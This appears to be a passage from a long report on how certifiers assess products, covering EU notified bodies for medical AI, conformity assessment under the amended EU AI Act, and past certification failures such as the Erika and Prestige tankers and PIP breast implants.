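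The questionnaire does cover pretrained models, which have already been trained for a general purpose. The manufacturer must explain why the pretraining suits the medical task, which may be difficult if another company trained the model and does not disclose the training data. The device could also change without any action by its manufacturer if that company replaced the model behind its online service. To keep the device within its certificate, the manufacturer would need a fixed version of the model or enough notice to test the new one.

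Tandem Health, which makes software for clinical paperwork, has certificates in the lower class IIa. Its coding assistant, which suggests diagnosis and procedure codes, received one in February 2026. According to Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, it was the second product based on a language model to be certified in class II. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* reports a later certificate for a tool that writes notes during consultations. These products are few and recent, so there is little experience for judging how well notified bodies assess language models.

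### How much evidence is public

Manufacturers must give notified bodies clinical evidence but do not have to publish it, so hospitals depend largely on journal articles. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no articles on 64 of 100 radiology products with a CE mark.

Antonissen and colleagues repeated the search in 2023:

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
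| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed article | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of effects beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Articles independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Articles with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

"Effects beyond accuracy" include better decisions by radiologists, changes in treatment, patients' health and costs. The three ChestLink studies mainly measure accuracy, so they would not count as evidence of such effects. The percentages for articles in 2023 cover only the 421 articles that the team added to the earlier survey.

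Much of the published evidence appeared after the products went on sale. Of the 85 products in both surveys, 39% had a peer-reviewed article in 2020 and 81% had one by 2023. Hospitals that bought early often had no published study to consult, although the notified body may have seen unpublished data.

These surveys measure transparency better than the quality of notified bodies' work. A product without a published article may have excellent test results in its confidential file. The surveys also cover CE-marked products in general, and manufacturers can put the mark on most class I devices without a notified body. Still, a hospital cannot check a confidential file, and a model's accuracy may depend on whether the hospital's patients resemble those in the test.

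Antonissen and colleagues also note that large trials of AI in breast cancer screening appeared after their search ended. Such trials remain rare in other areas. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found independent peer-reviewed articles for only 7 of 21 products and no evidence that any of them improved patients' outcomes.

Recalls and safety notices are another possible measure of how often certified devices fail, but they would probably miss many errors of this kind. A broken infusion pump is easy to notice, whereas a missed shadow on an X-ray may be discovered months later or never. Nash and colleagues add that people report few of the adverse events that medical devices cause. Few recalls could therefore mean that the software works well or that nobody has traced the harm back to it.

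### How long certification takes

The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked notified bodies how long they need to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer. Its figures for February 2026 cover all medical devices:

| Time | Quality-system certificate | Quality-system and product certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
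| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Signing the contract takes less than two months in 65% of cases. Most class IIb software would need only the quality-system certificate, so a manufacturer might expect to wait 12 to 18 months in total. AI developers may have a better model by then, but replacing the one under review could mean repeating part of the assessment.

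Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. In an earlier round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 had clients who asked to submit technical documentation late. The notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on assessments at the end of 2025, and 854 of their staff had relevant clinical expertise. At least one body, the Dutch company Scarlet, specialises in medical software, according to Medtech Insight's *Latest Notified Body Designated Under the EU’s MDR Is A Software Specialist*.

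Notified bodies had refused 989 of about 31,900 applications (3%) by February 2026, mostly for administrative reasons such as an incomplete application or a device outside the body's remit. The low rate does not show that they are lenient, because a manufacturer whose evidence is weak can withdraw its application or improve the device during the review. To judge how strict the bodies are, outsiders would need to know how many devices manufacturers changed or dropped because of an assessor's objections.

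The European Commission wants to abolish the five-year limit on certificates, which it considers a source of unnecessary cost and uncertainty. Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews in proportion to a device's risk, and that Team-NB has asked for changes to the plan. For machine-learning devices, the content of these reviews may matter more than the expiry date. An assessor would need recent test results from hospitals to notice drift, for example after a hospital buys new X-ray machines.

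## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

From 2 August 2028, notified bodies that assess new medical devices with machine learning will also have to check them against the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act covers many other systems it classes as high-risk, from safety controls in lifts to software that sorts job applications. But for most uses outside regulated products, the company that sells the system may do the assessment itself.

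### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act came into force in August 2024 and requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law requires a third-party assessment. It is also normally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives examples including scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name.

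Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which procedure applies to which systems. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in a personal capacity. With the amendments of July 2026, the rules are roughly as follows:

| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
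| Other uses in Annex III, such as exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Usually a notified body, under the procedure in the product law |
| Cars, aircraft, ship equipment, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Nobody, because any assessment takes place under the product law alone |

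A company that sells CV-sorting software to thousands of employers therefore needs no outside assessor. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks here are different. It describes limiting outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase".

For products, the high-risk classification depends on older laws mostly written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it therefore does not properly account for risks specific to AI. Most class I medical devices, for example, need no notified body, so even an unreliable model inside one is not high-risk by the product route.

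The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, a model that decides which car to send would normally not count, but one that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would.

The same law moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A notified body for machinery may therefore check much the same things under a different law. Ship equipment was in Section B from the start, so the Act does not require an AI Act assessor to check a radar that classifies objects. The EU's proposal to the IMO would introduce similar requirements through type approval instead.

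### How a provider assesses itself

Annex VI of the Act describes internal control, the procedure that does not involve a notified body. The provider checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plans for the system match the documentation.

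If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Public authorities can demand the documents later, but no outsider has to read them before the system goes on sale. A CE mark on recruitment software will therefore be the provider's own claim of conformity, while the mark on a class IIb medical device also involves a notified body. Employers who know the mark from medical devices could easily assume that a notified body has checked the software too.

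### How a notified body assesses a system

Annex VII describes the procedure for assessment by a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that it closely follows "Module H1", one of the standard procedures in EU product law. The notified body reviews the provider's quality system and the technical documentation for each AI system. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Annex VII*, the provider chooses the notified body and must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another one. This makes it harder for a provider to apply to several bodies at once and keep the most lenient.

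The notified body has a right to full access, including remote access, to the training, validation and test data if this is relevant and necessary for its work. Suppose a provider of face-recognition software reports 10 false matches in 10,000 tests, a rate of 0.1%. An assessor who can open the dataset might find that only 200 of the tests involved people over 70. Even if none of those 200 produced a false match, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate for this group is below about 1.5%, which is 15 times the reported average.

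The notified body may also ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This duty is stronger than the one in IACS's rules for ship software, where the surveyor mainly watches the supplier repeat a selection of tests.

A notified body can access the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the system and submitted a reasoned request. This restriction could limit security testing. For an adversarial test like the one in Bureau Veritas' example, testers usually calculate the most damaging pixel changes from the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training. A tester without the parameters can search by trial and error, but this takes many more attempts and may miss weaknesses.

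If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions of the assessment and any conditions. If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data were inadequate has to retrain the model before applying again.

After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the provider periodically, may run more tests during these audits, and may visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems.

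These powers allow much more than a document review, but the procedure does not require a trial in real conditions like the one aboard Ambition. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting pass marks, which leaves as much room for inconsistent decisions as the medical notified bodies' questionnaire does.

### What a notified body needs for its designation

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help design, sell or use the kind of system they assess, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A classification society that works as a "proactive technical partner" would have to keep that role clearly separate from any assessments under the Act.

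A notified body must always have enough staff who understand data, the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. It may use outside experts, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. It must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. The Act sets no minimum amount, so a policy may not cover the harm from a faulty system with millions of users.

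A national authority checks these points before it designates the body. Germany plans to use its existing authorities for each product law, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's page *Notification*. The Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator, will handle radio equipment. This avoids setting up a new authority, but the staff who supervise assessors of radio equipment will also need to judge whether those assessors understand machine learning.

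The amended Act divides the competence of notified bodies into 22 codes. Eleven refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology. To assess software like ChestLink, a body would need the code for medical devices and the one for AI that processes images and video. For a medical chatbot like Prof. Valmed, it would need the codes for medical devices and generative AI.

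The codes should stop a body that knows only conventional software from taking on every AI product, but some are very broad. One code covers all generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. A body that has shown it can assess a chatbot for doctors might therefore hold the same technology code as one that has assessed an image generator. The authority would have to look at each body's experience to tell them apart.

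### New dates and old products

The European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, acknowledging delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, as well as a lack of harmonised standards. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support.

BSI (2026) opposed this link in a position paper on the draft. Companies use harmonised standards voluntarily and nobody can be sure when they will be ready, so BSI argued that such a link would discourage certifiers from investing in staff. It asked for fixed dates, and the final law, signed on 8 July 2026, contains them:

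| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant new date, it may keep selling the same type and model without a new certificate, provided the design does not change significantly. Oxipit could therefore keep selling today's ChestLink after August 2028 with only its medical device certificate. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

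Under this exemption, a manufacturer has a reason to keep an outdated machine learning model on the market if retraining counts as a significant change of design. If retraining doesn't count, the model's behaviour could change considerably without any assessment under the AI Act. The amending law does not mention retraining in this context.

The Commission can also reduce what notified bodies have to check. By August 2027, it must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the overlapping requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert for companies, advises them to monitor these decisions closely.

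### The dispute over training data

The Commission's draft would also have removed notified bodies' explicit rights to examine datasets and models when they assess AI in regulated products. BSI objected that these bodies would "no longer be allowed to review or test datasets", and that bias or gaps in the data might go undetected.

BSI may have overstated the effect. The assessment would still have covered the Act's data requirements, and medical notified bodies already ask manufacturers why their data represent the intended patients. BSI also sells such assessments, so it had a commercial interest in keeping them thorough. But its main argument was sound, because a manufacturer can answer a question about its data with a well-written summary, and an assessor with no right to see the data cannot find the groups or errors that the summary leaves out.

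As BSI wanted, the final EU text keeps notified bodies' rights to examine datasets, demand or run further tests and, as a last resort, obtain the model. These rights apply to medical devices and the other products in Section A. The text also keeps the rule that a provider must retrain a model if its training data was inadequate.

### One standard so far

If a provider follows harmonised standards, its system is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. Following the standards can also remove the need for an outside assessor. For example, a provider of face-recognition software may assess its own system if it fully applies them. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. For a product with high-risk AI, manufacturers may use that choice only if they follow standards or equivalent Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

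The Commission asked the European standards organisations for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The first standard covers the provider's quality management system. It can help an assessor decide whether a company controls its development process, but not how many false matches a face-recognition system should be allowed to make. The presumption of conformity also requires a citation in the EU's Official Journal, and the timeline does not record one for this standard.

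Biometric providers will need a notified body until the other standards arrive, because they cannot apply the full set before then. Demand for assessors could therefore be highest at the start, when few bodies are designated, and fall later. This makes it risky for a certifier to hire many biometrics specialists now. Manufacturers of most medical devices with AI will still need a notified body once the standards are complete, because medical device law requires one.

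### Too few assessors, too little time

The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but in May 2026 Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, warned that designation procedures could begin only after the EU and its member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that legislators had let almost two years pass "largely unused" and expected bottlenecks towards the end of the transition.

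According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. Commercial websites give conflicting counts of the bodies already designated under the AI Act, so a provider should look for its chosen body on the official list. If Team-NB's forecast was right, no medical notified body had been designated under the Act by December 2026.

The schedule would then be very tight. There are 19 months between the start of January 2027 and 2 August 2028. If a body needed six months to obtain its designation, 13 months would remain for certification, and most medical notified bodies take more than a year to issue a new certificate even without the additional AI requirements.

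Lawmakers eased this problem by letting existing notified bodies for medical devices and other Section A products assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act. These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Their existing designation must have covered certain points in Article 31, including independence and staff competence.

The last condition is difficult to apply. BSI points out that authorities assessed the staff of medical notified bodies on their knowledge of medical devices, not AI, because the AI Act did not yet exist. Few medical bodies would qualify for the temporary arrangement under a strict reading of the condition, but nearly all would under a generous one, including some with no staff who could judge a training dataset.

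It is also unclear when the arrangement ends. The preamble to the amending law describes an 18-month power that would expire in January 2028, six months before the rules for products take effect. The binding article only requires the bodies to apply within the 18 months, and does not specify whether a body may continue its assessments while the authority considers its application. BSI had asked lawmakers to clarify what bodies could do during that period, but the final text leaves much of this to the authorities.

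There seems to be no public figure for how many notified-body staff can assess machine learning. General staff numbers are a poor substitute, because each assessment needs knowledge of both medical devices and data science. An assessor who knows how to review an infusion pump may not recognise that a test set contains images of the same patients as the training set, and a data scientist who spots this may not know which missed findings would harm a patient. Notified bodies also have to compete with AI companies for data scientists.

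In October 2025, Team-NB told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Team-NB asked for compensation for rising costs and warned that unnecessarily detailed qualification requirements would force its members to employ large staffs. Its members would benefit from lighter requirements, but a rule that required a separate specialist for every kind of model could leave smaller bodies unable to take part.

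### Old assessors or new ones

Team-NB and BSI both want the EU to rely on its existing notified bodies. These bodies already certify products with AI under the supervision of public authorities, and have shown that they meet the requirements on independence and documented procedures. BSI therefore proposes treating designation under the AI Act as an extension of their current scope. An authority would check only what is new, such as the ability to test datasets.

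The proposal seems the most practical way to get enough assessors by 2028. The product knowledge is also valuable, because the seriousness of a model's error depends on what the product does with it. But the proposal works only if the authority checks AI skills thoroughly. An authority under pressure to avoid a bottleneck might accept a training course as evidence of competence, and the temporary arrangement gives it little time to observe how a body performs.

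The amended Act partly meets BSI's proposal. A body can submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and authorities must build on existing procedures. However, this option exists only if the product law provides for it. BSI noted that the current medical devices law does not, so medical notified bodies may have to wait for another amendment before they can use it.

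Jacobs and colleagues report a more basic criticism from other scholars, that the EU has entrusted these assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. Like the medical device law, Article 31 limits conflicts of interest but leaves the notified body with an incentive to keep its client.

Replacing the existing notified bodies with new AI specialists would not solve this problem. A start-up with three large clients could depend more on each of them than BSI does on any one manufacturer. Public assessors would not depend commercially on the companies they assess, but governments would have to recruit the same scarce experts.

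The amended Act contains one exception to the provider's choice. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission. The same applies to such systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must then entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assessment from the body if it does the work badly.

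BSI had asked for a firm role for notified bodies in these cases, and lawmakers changed the draft's "may entrust" to "shall entrust". BSI had also asked for clear criteria for choosing among notified bodies, but the article contains none. If the Commission chooses independently of the provider, an assessor will have less reason to please the company it assesses. The exception will apply to few systems. It excludes AI related to regulated products where the provider built the system on its own model. Most uses in Annex III need no notified body, so the exception will mainly concern biometric systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules that do not require a certificate from a notified body.

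## Wrong certificates: the tankers Erika and Prestige and the PIP breast implants

Certifiers have assessed machine learning for only a few years, so most evidence of how their certificates go wrong comes from their older business. Two oil tankers broke up while holding valid class certificates, and a French company sold breast implants filled with the wrong silicone under a certificate from a German notified body. In each case, inquiries and courts later reconstructed what the certifier had examined.

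### The Erika's ballast tanks

The Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. Rescuers saved the whole crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The *Report of the enquiry into the sinking of the Erika*, by France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the loss to one of the No. 2 ballast tanks, a pair of side tanks that held seawater. These tanks had lost almost all their coating, and heated oil in neighbouring tanks caused condensation that worsened the rust.

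Surveyors had known about the Erika's rust for years. In April 1997, Bureau Veritas, which then classed the ship, judged its No. 2 tanks unacceptable, with up to 19% of the steel's thickness gone in places. The ship's manager wanted to transfer it to the Italian classification society RINA, whose surveyor spent two days aboard in February 1998. The surveyor reported that the tanks were in extremely bad condition, with cracked frames and badly corroded ladders, and would not accept the ship without major repairs.

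A yard in Montenegro carried out repairs that summer. RINA conducted a special survey, the most thorough kind. A company it had approved took about 7,000 thickness readings, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size. Some frames under the deck in the No. 2 tanks had lost as much as 27% of their thickness. The yard replaced much of the deck structure, but at least one new plate was 12 mm thick where the original had been 16 mm. RINA recorded the thinner plate in its own report and then gave the Erika its highest class.

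RINA split the next annual survey into two visits. In August 1999, its surveyor examined only the engine and the system that keeps explosive gas out of the cargo tanks. On the second visit, from 22 to 24 November, the surveyor entered the ballast tanks and saw that some beams under the deck had thinned, but nobody measured them. RINA asked for measurements before January 2000, and the ship sank 18 days after the survey ended. CPEM notes that such recommendations go beyond a normal annual survey, which makes them "more worrying".

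Many other inspectors visited the Erika in its last 18 months, but almost none of them could see the problem.

| Inspector | Date | Did they inspect the No. 2 tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| RINA, special survey | June–August 1998 | Yes, with thickness readings |
| Oil companies, seven inspections | November 1998–December 1999 | No |
| Port authorities in Italy and Russia | May and November 1999 | No |
| Surveyor for the flag state | May 1999 | Unknown, because CPEM did not receive the report |
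| RINA, annual survey | August 1999 | No |
| RINA, annual survey | November 1999 | Yes, without thickness readings |

Port authorities and oil companies usually inspect a tanker while it loads or unloads, when it is hard to enter the tanks, so they relied on documents, many of them from RINA. BP's inspector quoted RINA's remark about "poor coating" and a 26% loss of thickness in the No. 2 tanks, listed many other faults, and refused approval until the owner had fixed them. The inspector thus reached a stricter verdict than RINA had, partly by using RINA's own file.

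CPEM's calculations show that the worn hull as a whole could have survived the storm if every connection inside it had been sound. The disaster began with one weak part of the frame in the starboard No. 2 tank. A bulkhead cracked, the frames around it weakened, and the side of the ship tore away. The average loss of thickness was therefore a poor measure of the danger, because the ship's survival depended on its weakest parts.

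RINA disputed its share of the blame. According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's preliminary investigation attributed the loss to an initial crack below the waterline that was "misjudged and mishandled" for 18 hours. CPEM also describes a failure that spread over many hours, but found that the crew's transfers of liquid between tanks had reduced the forces on the hull. Even if a better response could have saved the ship, mishandling the crack would not explain why a ship with RINA's highest class cracked.

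### RINA's conviction

France prosecuted RINA along with the oil company Total and the people who controlled the ship's owner and manager. RINA had classed the ship for the owner, issued safety certificates for Malta, and audited the manager's safety system. In 2010, the Paris appeal court upheld RINA's pollution conviction and €375,000 fine, and France's highest court left the conviction in place (Cour de cassation, 2012).

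Experts appointed by the French courts concluded that the corrosion went far beyond what a classification society should accept and that RINA should have been able to detect it in its 1999 surveys. ITIC's *Erika* (2024), a case summary by an insurer of maritime professionals, reports that RINA paid victims €35.8 million. That was about 7% of the total damage, which ITIC puts at roughly €500 million.

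The basis for this payment matters to other certifiers. An international convention directs claims for oil pollution to the shipowner and protects people who perform services for the ship, unless they acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. According to a summary by the IOPC Funds (2013), the intergovernmental funds that compensate victims of oil spills, the Cour de cassation decided that a classification society can claim this protection but that RINA had lost it by acting recklessly. ITIC calls the case "negligent certification", which understates the court's finding of recklessness. Under the court's reading, a society that was merely careless might have owed the victims nothing.

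### The Prestige and the tank nobody inspected

The American Bureau of Shipping had classed the tanker Prestige since its launch in 1976. On 13 November 2002, part of its structure failed off northwest Spain. The Spanish authorities refused it a port and ordered it out to sea, as ITIC's *Prestige* recounts. It sank six days later, and more than 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal.

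ABS had carried out a special survey in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001. According to Professional Mariner, the surveyors found corrosion in the No. 3 side tanks, and the yard replaced 363 tons of steel, much of it in those tanks. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), a regional office then sent summaries of the survey reports to the head office in Houston, which renewed the certificate for five years the next day without the full report on steel thickness.

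The Prestige had its last annual survey in the United Arab Emirates in May 2002. The surveyor did not inspect the tank where the failure began six months later. Spain identified the failed part as a bulkhead of the starboard No. 3 tank, so the ship probably broke in an area that a yard had repaired 18 months earlier.

That tank could carry either oil or seawater, and ABS's rules for such tanks were laxer than those for tanks that carried only seawater. In October 2001, after a structural failure on another of its tankers, the Castor, ABS recognised this as a mistake and concluded that surveyors should inspect both kinds of tank every year on certain older ships. It had not put the change into effect by the time of the Prestige's last survey. A rule requiring two surveyors at special surveys of such tankers took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the survey in Guangzhou, where no more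 than one surveyor was present at a time.

In 1996 and 1998, an ABS subsidiary ran a computer analysis called SafeHull on two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the Prestige. Spain argued that the results showed which parts were prone to fatigue and corrosion. ABS did not pass the results to the Prestige's surveyors, on the grounds that fatigue depends on each ship's cargo, route and water temperature. In the Erika case, CPEM similarly found that most of the eight ships in the series had structural problems but the societies that classed them did not exchange information. ABS's reasoning is plausible for steel but would be much weaker for software, because two ships that run the same version of a vessel detector share its faults.

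The surveys may not have caused the disaster. In a report described by MarineLink, ABS suggested that the hull might have been damaged after the last survey, while the Prestige transferred oil to or from other ships at St Petersburg. ABS had no evidence of such damage, although a sister ship had suffered similar damage in 1989. If this explanation is right, even a perfect survey in May would not have found the fault.

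### Spain and France against ABS

Spain sued ABS in New York in 2003. The trial court dismissed the case in 2010, ruling that a classification society has no duty to a coastal state not to be reckless if the two have no existing relationship. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2012 for a different reason. It assumed that ABS might have such a duty, but found that Spain had too little evidence for a jury to conclude that ABS had breached it.

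| Spain's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| ABS called for annual inspections of ballast tanks in 2000 but did not impose them | The proposal did not cover the tank that failed |
| ABS proposed computer analysis of older ships but did not require it | No society then used it in surveys of existing ships |
| Houston renewed the certificate without the full thickness report | Houston had a summary stating that the regional office had reviewed all the readings |
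| ABS ignored a captain's fax about serious defects in August 2002 | The fax was addressed to a subsidiary, and nothing showed that it reached ABS |
| ABS rejected a surveyor's advice in 1998 to downgrade some ballast tanks | The advice concerned different tanks, and nothing showed that rejecting it was reckless |

The ruling left open whether ABS had surveyed the Prestige well. Spain had conceded that classification societies are exempt from liability for ordinary negligence. It had also built its case on decisions at the American head office, so it could not win by showing that surveyors in China or the Emirates had made mistakes. In the lower court, Spain had argued that the last surveyor broke ABS's own rules by not inspecting the tank. It did not pursue this argument on appeal, and the court never decided whether it was true.

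After the Erika sank, ABS claimed in its magazine that it was reviewing the survey records of the 900 ships in its class that were more than 20 years old. It is undisputed that ABS never did so in any meaningful way. The court decided that this announcement did not create a legal duty to check future thickness reports in Houston.

France brought its own case in Bordeaux in April 2010, asking for €67.5 million in clean-up costs (IOPC Funds, 2010). ABS replied that it shared the immunity of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state. The dispute lasted until 2019, when France's highest court rejected ABS's argument (Cour de cassation, 2019). The court reasoned that a society can claim a state's immunity only when it issues safety certificates for that state, and that classing a ship for its owner is a separate activity, even if the same surveyor does both.

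ABS then argued that the oil pollution convention covers classification societies under the Erika judgment, so the convention's six-year time limit for claims applied and had expired. The Bordeaux court agreed in February 2025, as Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025) reports. The Erika judgment, which made RINA pay, could therefore let ABS avoid a trial. The French state and the compensation fund, which has a similar claim, have both appealed. According to the fund's update, IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025), the fund is asking for about €14.4 million and argues that French law's ten-year limit applies instead. More than two decades after the spill, the French courts had not yet examined whether ABS did its work properly.

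### Immunity at the EU court

The EU's Court of Justice considered the question of immunity in 2020. More than 1,000 people had drowned when a ferry registered in Panama sank in the Red Sea. RINA had classed and certified the ship, and survivors and relatives sued it in Genoa, its home city. RINA claimed immunity on the ground that it had acted under Panama's sovereign powers.

The court decided that the EU's ordinary rules on civil jurisdiction cover such a claim unless the society was exercising public powers (Agence Europe, *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel may be brought to justice*). The judgment goes further than the French one of 2019 because it covers certificates issued for a flag state as well as private classification. But it only decides whether victims can bring a case. They still have to prove that the certifier was at fault and that the fault caused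 the loss.

Winning compensation from a classification society can be difficult. Relatives of people who died on the ferry Estonia in 1994 sued Bureau Veritas and the shipbuilder Meyer Werft in 1996 for €40.8 million. After decades of delays, a French court rejected the claim (Baird Maritime's *French court rejects 1994 ferry disaster compensation claim*).

### PIP's implants

The tankers' surveyors overlooked or underestimated defects. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer in the south of France, deliberately deceived its certifier. PIP hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system and examined the design file, which specified an approved medical silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for this use.

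Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. Before the visits, employees hid the industrial silicone and prepared records that mentioned only the approved gel. The auditors checked whether PIP had suitable procedures and paperwork showing that staff followed them. They did not test implants or examine the company's business records.

More visits of the same kind would have done little to help, because PIP could prepare for each one. A chemical test of a finished implant or a comparison of gel purchases with implant sales could have exposed the fraud. For example, a company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its supplier invoiced it for only three tonnes, an auditor could spot the discrepancy without understanding silicone.

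The French regulator discovered the industrial silicone during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide, including about 30,000 in France, had PIP implants, and many had them removed as a precaution. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

### What TÜV Rheinland owed the patients

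Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device law of the time required.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court accepted that the law aimed to protect patients but left the conditions for compensation to each country, and Schmitt then lost her case in Germany.

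Under the judgment, a notified body's duty to investigate grows with the evidence it has. This gives it an incentive to look at less evidence, since doing so may reduce the duty. A court can still find that it had a duty to investigate if it should have noticed the warning signs.

French courts disagreed on this point. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too, which is true, but certification is of little use if it works only when manufacturers are honest.

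### A fake hip implant

In 2012, journalists from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether notified bodies would approve a product whose documents showed it was dangerous. They invented a Chinese manufacturer and wrote a file for a metal hip implant. The design resembled that of a real implant that had been recalled because it failed early and released metal into patients' bodies. A Slovak notified body reviewed the file and indicated that it would approve the implant.

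PIP's auditors had received false documents, but the fake hip's problem was in the file itself. The investigation did not measure how common such lapses were, because the journalists did not choose the notified bodies at random and stopped before any of them issued a certificate. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, however, and if one in ten is too lenient, a manufacturer that approaches five at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one lenient body.

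### Ordinary performance

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often certificates are wrong. The Paris Memorandum, an agreement among European countries and Canada on port inspections, publishes broader evidence. Each year it compares classification societies by how often inspectors detain a ship for a fault they attribute to the society that certified it. The rate is well below 1% of inspections for the large IACS members, but much higher for a few small societies.

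The comparison can identify societies that miss visible defects or certify neglected ships, but it is less useful for defects like those of the two tankers. Port authorities inspected the Erika eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice, but CPEM found that none of these authorities ever thoroughly inspected its internal structure. The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster* reports that the Prestige had five inspections after 1998, with four minor deficiencies and no detentions. By this measure, the Prestige looked like a good ship. The figures also depend on the shipowners, since a society with careful owners will have fewer detentions even if its surveyors are no better than others'.

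Ship losses have fallen a great deal. The insurer Allianz counted 26 large ships lost in 2023, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Spills of more than 700 tonnes from tankers, as counted by the industry body ITOPF, have fallen too:

| Decade | Average number of large tanker spills per year |
|---|---|
| 1970s | About 25 |
| 1980s | About 9 |
| 1990s | About 8 |
| 2000s | About 3 |
| 2010s | About 2 |

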